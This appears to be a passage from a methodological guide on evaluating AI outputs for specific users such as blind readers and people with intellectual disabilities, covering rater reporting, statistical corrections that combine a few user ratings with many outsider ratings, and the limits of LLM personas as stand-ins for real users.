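Fifteen participants are often too few to show which of two systems is better. If five of 15 people made a mistake with one system and two of 15 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who borrows the figure of 15 from device testing should use it to find faults, and calculate the sample size for comparisons separately.

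Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2010) is a European standard for text that people with intellectual disabilities can read and understand. According to e-Include's *European standards for easy-to-read*, people with intellectual disabilities must review a text for it to count as easy-to-read rather than merely simplified. A fluent editor therefore can't meet the standard just by following every rule about short sentences.

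This is cheaper than a device test, and reviewers can get a confusing sentence changed before publication. But a few reviewers' approval doesn't show how many other readers will understand the text. The standard also relies on publishers' honesty, because Inclusion Europe lets anyone use its easy-to-read logo without asking permission, as long as the publication follows the guidelines.

AI makes it more tempting to skip the review because software can produce a plausible simplified text in seconds. Šveřepa and El Amrani, in *We Want to Understand the World We Live In*, report that some organisations already use AI to write plain-language documents, and that these don't always make sense. They also point out that easy-to-read work has given people with intellectual disabilities jobs, which they would lose if publishers left them out.

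### What should a report state about its raters?

A reader can't judge whether ratings suit an output's audience without knowing who gave them. Descriptions like "three annotators" or "expert evaluation" are too vague. The table lists the details that matter most.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many people from each group rated each output | A study with eight BLV educators may have had only one per comparison |
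| How researchers recruited people and checked eligibility | One school or mailing list may reach only one kind of user |
| Characteristics that could affect the ratings | People who were born blind may want different descriptions from those who lost their sight later |
| What raters could see, hear or look up | Someone who has the picture may not notice a gap in its description |
| The exact question, and whose opinion it asked for | A parent's own preference may differ from their guess at a child's |
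| Which group judged which quality | Approval from sighted people may cover accuracy but not usefulness |
| Separate results for each group | An average can hide opposite preferences |
| Whom the researchers excluded, and why | Removing unusual answers can remove unusual users |

The FDA also asks device makers who run task-based tests to report the training participants received, what counted as success, and every error that could have caused harm. An AI developer could do the same for a failed task, since a 5% error rate is more serious if the errors lead people to take a double dose of medicine than if they make people miss a bus.

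The participant characteristics researchers should record depend on the output. *Using Tactile Charts to Support Comprehension and Learning of Complex Visualizations* (2025), a study with blind and low-vision people, asked participants when and how they had lost their sight, how much they could see and what education they had. For simplified text, researchers should record reading level and first language. For captions, they should record hearing and how often participants use captions.

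Detailed profiles can identify people, particularly in small communities. A table that gives the age, sex and years of experience of each of eight blind teachers could let their colleagues recognise them. Researchers can publish age ranges and group totals instead, and let participants decline the most personal questions. In the tactile chart study, the question about diagnosis was optional.

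## What can be done when only a few target users can take part?

A small number of ratings from target users can correct a much larger set from outsiders. Outsiders rate many items, and both groups rate a few. The shared items reveal how much higher or lower users' ratings are on average, and researchers add that difference to the outsiders' mean:

estimate = outsiders' mean on many items + mean of (user rating − outsider rating) on the shared items

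Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction since the 1970s. They take a measurement that is easy to collect on a large sample and one that is harder to collect on a small sample, a design called *double sampling*. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers introduced the same formula in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a model's predictions.

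### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B answer the same requests, and each rating is A's score minus B's. On 2,000 requests, outsiders' ratings average −0.30, which favours B. On 100 other requests that both groups rate, users' ratings average 0.50 points higher than outsiders'. The corrected estimate of users' mean rating is −0.30 + 0.50 = 0.20, which favours A.

The uncertainty comes from both sets of ratings. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for outsiders' ratings and 1.2 for the gap between the groups, the standard error is:

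√(1.2²/100 + 1.5²/2,000) = 0.125

The 95% interval is therefore about −0.04 to 0.44, so users might still slightly favour B. With 400 shared requests and the same averages, it would be about 0.07 to 0.33, which is good evidence that users favour A. The outsiders' ratings alone would give an interval of −0.37 to −0.23, which would wrongly look like strong evidence that users favour B.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the shared requests. Even unlimited outside ratings would narrow the first interval by only about 4%.

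### When are the outsiders' ratings worth including?

Researchers could also ignore the outsiders and average the users' 100 ratings. That average is also free of the error that outsiders share, so the outsiders' ratings are worth including only if they make the estimate more precise.

Subtracting an outsider's rating from a user's removes the variation they have in common, but it adds the outsider's random error. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when outsiders' ratings greatly outnumber users' ratings, there is a net gain only if the variance of the outsiders' ratings is less than twice their covariance with the users' ratings. If both groups' ratings have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5. In the example, the correlation would be 0.68.

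Some substitutes would fail this test. In the study of audio description, an LLM judge's clarity scores correlated at only 0.39 with the ratings of blind and low-vision participants. If the two sets of scores varied equally, correcting the judge's scores would give a less precise estimate than the participants' ratings alone.

A weight, w, can reduce the influence of weakly related ratings:

estimate = users' mean on the shared items + w × (outsiders' mean on many items − outsiders' mean on the shared items)

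A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the outsiders' ratings. The best weight is higher when the two groups' ratings are more closely related. In the example, it is about 0.65 with 100 shared requests and 0.57 with 400. The table shows the margin of error on each side of the estimate, assuming users' ratings also have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Method | 100 shared requests | 400 shared requests |
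|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings alone | ±0.29 | ±0.15 |
| Original correction | ±0.24 | ±0.13 |
| Correction with the best weight | ±0.22 | ±0.12 |

With the best weight, 100 user ratings are about as informative as 180 used alone. This helps, but having users rate four times as many requests helps more than any choice of formula.

Researchers have to estimate the best weight from the shared ratings, which is risky when there are few of them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed ratings, the weighted correction beats the users' ratings alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of shared items. The threshold is 0.35 with 10 items and 0.10 with 100.

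Using the same ratings to choose the weight and compute the estimate also makes the interval too narrow. In a test by Mani and colleagues with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions correlated with the labels at 0.81. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the shared items in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. The correlation then has to be somewhat higher for the method to help.

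### What the correction assumes

The shared items must be a random sample of the items the researchers want to know about. Suppose researchers give blind participants only the shortest descriptions to save them time. If sighted raters undervalue detail, the gap between the groups may be larger for long descriptions, and the correction would then be too small. Song and colleagues warn that this assumption usually can't be checked from the data, so researchers should choose the shared items at random before anyone rates them.

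The users must also represent the target population, and their number matters as well as the number of ratings. The interval of −0.04 to 0.44 treats the 100 differences as independent, as if 100 users each rated one request. If users differ in how strongly they prefer A, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error depends on how many people share the work:

| Who rates the 100 shared requests | Margin of error |
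|---|---|
| 100 users, one request each | ±0.24 |
| 20 users, five requests each | ±0.29 |
| 5 users, 20 requests each | ±0.42 |

The last figure would be larger still with the usual statistical allowance for so few people.

Each system needs its own correction. Suppose outsiders score A 0.50 points too low and B correctly. A single correction averaged over both systems would add 0.25 to each score and leave B's 0.30-point lead unchanged. Mozer shows that collecting more user ratings doesn't reduce this kind of error. The earlier example avoids it because each rating is already a difference between A and B.

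If a model supplies the cheap ratings, developers need to keep the user ratings they use for the correction out of its training data. Otherwise, the model would fit those ratings unusually well, and its errors would look smaller than they are.

The correction also adjusts an average, not the individual ratings. It can put two systems in the right order, but a reward model trained on the 2,000 outside judgments would still learn the outsiders' preferences.

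### Can outsiders estimate what users would say?

Outside raters can estimate how users would respond instead of giving their own opinion. The psychological experiments on perspective-taking give little reason to expect this to work well, but they didn't test it as a way of rating text. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it that way and compared people's estimates with those of language models.

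The study asked people and language models to estimate what share of men, women or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. For each of the 120 comments, a separate set of at least 50 crowdworkers from the group in question said whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who did served as the correct answer. Some of the people making estimates belonged to the group they were estimating for and others didn't, and none of them saw the crowdworkers' answers.

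People outside a group estimated its judgments less accurately than people inside it, especially when women estimated men's judgments. But a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a smaller average error than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many group members would find a comment toxic, and their guesses varied a lot. Averaging several people's guesses helped only up to a point, because the guesses shared some errors.

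A single model estimate of women's judgments was about as accurate as asking three to five women directly, which isn't a demanding standard. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the share among four randomly chosen women will typically be off by about 23 percentage points. With ten women, the typical error falls to 14 points, and unlike the model's error, it keeps shrinking as more women answer. But matching the model's estimates for 1,000 comments would take 3,000 to 5,000 direct answers, so the model could save a great deal of work.

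The models did worse on smaller groups. In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, one model's error rose as the group became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at estimating how men's and non-binary people's judgments of a comment would differ. This is a serious limitation because many target populations are small.

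The wording of the question matters too. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, which is clearer than asking someone to imagine being a member of that group. The models sometimes gave worse estimates when they reasoned at length, because they shifted from estimating people's answers to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

These results may not carry over to image descriptions or captions. Men and women can read the same comment, and models have probably learned from a great deal of text about what each group finds offensive. But a sighted rater estimating a blind reader's judgment has to allow for a difference in what the two can perceive. In the study of diagram descriptions, even sighted educators of blind pupils did not favour the same models as blind and low-vision educators.

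### Does it help to reweight the raters?

When a panel contains too many of one kind of user, researchers can give more weight to the others. In the earlier example, totally blind people made up 80% of the panel but only a quarter of all users, which inflated support for answer A. Weighting each group to match its share of all users would remove that error on average.

Weighting the answers makes the results less precise. In a panel of 20, the four people with some sight would carry three quarters of the weight. If opinions varied equally within each group, the panel would be about as informative as seven users chosen at random.

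Reweighting can't help if the panel has no target users. Song and colleagues describe the general requirement, called *positivity* or *overlap*, that every kind of person who matters must have some chance of being in the labelled data. Researchers could weight 1,000 sighted raters to match blind people's ages, sexes and education, but the result would still describe sighted people. Matching demographics also did little to improve the guesses of the crowdworkers who judged the emotions behind social media posts.

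If an output is meant for only one group, such as beginning readers, reweighting a mixed panel means discarding everyone else's judgments. Reweighting is more useful when an output is meant for several groups and all of them took part.

### Can a language model play the user?

Developers can tell a language model that it has low vision or is a beginner, then have it answer questions or rate outputs as that person. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared such *personas* with real people, using the recent models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

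One test used published data on 56 people with low vision. The models received each person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and letter-chart score, and had to copy sentences labelled with smaller and smaller print sizes, stopping when that person could no longer read them. They mostly stopped at the print size matching the letter-chart score. But some people can identify single letters and still fail to read sentences of the same size, particularly if they have damage to the centre of the retina. None of the models predicted people's limits better than the letter-chart score alone, which was off by an average of one and a half lines on an eye chart. A simple regression on the same three facts partly predicted who read worse than their score suggested, so the models failed to use relevant information they had been given.

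In another test, 14 models named objects in clear photographs while pretending to have blurred vision. At the strongest blur, people could only guess, but the models still named 84% to 98% of the photographs correctly. When Chen blurred the photographs instead, every model did worse, and seven lost about as much accuracy as people did. Developers who want to simulate poor sight should therefore change the image rather than ask a model to pretend, though Chen's image filter still predicted individual readers poorly.

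The personas of subtitle viewers were too alike. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two lines of subtitles to three, while only 14 of 27 hearing English speakers did. Every persona preferred two lines. The models also chose two lines when given no persona, so a developer who tested only the deaf and hard-of-hearing personas would have wrongly credited the personas for the perfect match. The personas reproduced none of the seven clear differences between groups of viewers across the tasks.

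Earlier tests had similar results. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) found that models could describe colour blindness correctly. But when told to play a colour-blind person, they still read colour-vision test plates like someone with normal vision, according to Chen's summary. In the newer study, two of the three models changed how they sorted colours, but they did much worse than a textbook rule and usually produced the green-blind pattern when playing a red-blind person.

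Examples of a person's own answers help a model simulate that person more than a description does. *Not There Yet* (Natalie, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate 40 people with low vision. Chen reports that its agreement with them was 0.59 when it was given only information about their vision, and 0.70 when it was also given one of their answers. In Chen's subtitle study, models given ten of a viewer's own choices predicted the other 20 about as well as a simple statistical predictor did. Adding the persona to those ten choices made no difference, so developers still needed choices from the real viewer.

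Models can estimate how users will perform better than they can imitate those users. When Chen asked the three models to estimate how accurately people with each level of blur would name the objects, their estimates captured 80% to 98% of the real loss in accuracy. Amin and colleagues also found that models can estimate a group's average fairly well. But an average doesn't show how much users differ, and some of the estimates were badly wrong. For one visual illusion that strongly misleads people, two models predicted almost no effect.

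### Simulated learners and satisfied customers

A persona can change a judge's verdict without making it more accurate. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges compared two models' answers to programming problems while playing different users. One model won 3% of comparisons when the judge played a beginner and 91% when it played an advanced programmer. When a model also rewrote the problems to suit each user, those figures became 77% and 58%. Only real beginners can show whether 3% or 77% is closer to their own view.

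Simulated children raise the same problem. Adults approved of the simulated child in KIDBench, but this shows only that it matched their idea of a child.

LLM judges can also rate answers too highly. In Zhang, Liu and August (2026), *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, models adapted their answers to facts about a user from earlier conversations. People judged the adapted answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated them as better. The models also agreed strongly with one another about which facts were relevant, but picked out 20–40% more facts than people did. The human judges were recruited annotators reading other people's conversations, so the users themselves might have rated the answers higher or lower.

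Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had a model play older adults, young adults, experts and busy workers who asked AI agents to do tasks on websites. The simulated older adults were the least satisfied, at 3.10 out of 5 compared with 3.59 for the experts. The agents completed fewer of the older adults' tasks, but part of the gap could reflect the model's stereotype of an older person. Li and colleagues say that simulated ratings can't replace real users' feedback. They also cite a comparison with 451 people, in which simulated users were more polite than real ones and gave more complete information at the start. Testing with simulated users may therefore hide problems that appear when a real person leaves something out.

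### What to check a substitute against

Every substitute needs a comparison with real users, but the comparison should test the particular way it is likely to fail.

| Substitute | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| Raters who estimate users' answers | Users' own answers to the same items, and the raters' own opinions, to see whether estimating helped |
| Reweighted raters | The number of people from each group of users, and ratings from users recruited in another way |
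| A model that estimates users' answers | The share of users who gave each answer, separately for each group and type of output |
| A model that plays a user | Real people with the same characteristics, the model without the persona, and a simple rule based on the facts in the prompt |

Chen recommends the last two comparisons in the table. Without them, a persona can look successful because the model's usual answer happens to match the users', or because the prompt reveals the answer. Researchers should also check results for individual items and people, since a simulation can get the average right but fail to predict which people will have trouble with which items.

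The users must judge independently of the substitute. In *Focus Where It Counts*, the four people with low vision agreed well with the system's choices of important objects in 120 images (a kappa of 0.70). But they had a description by GPT-5 and a list of candidate objects, which may have drawn their attention to the objects the system chose. Only one participant judged each image, so the study can't show how much the four would have agreed with each other.

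A substitute that passes these checks can supply the ratings in the correction formula that don't come from users. For example, a model could estimate users' ratings of 2,000 descriptions, and both the model and users could rate another 100 chosen at random. The gap between the two sets of ratings for those 100 would show any consistent error in the model's estimates. If the correlation were too low, the researchers could discard the model's estimates and would still have 100 ratings from users.
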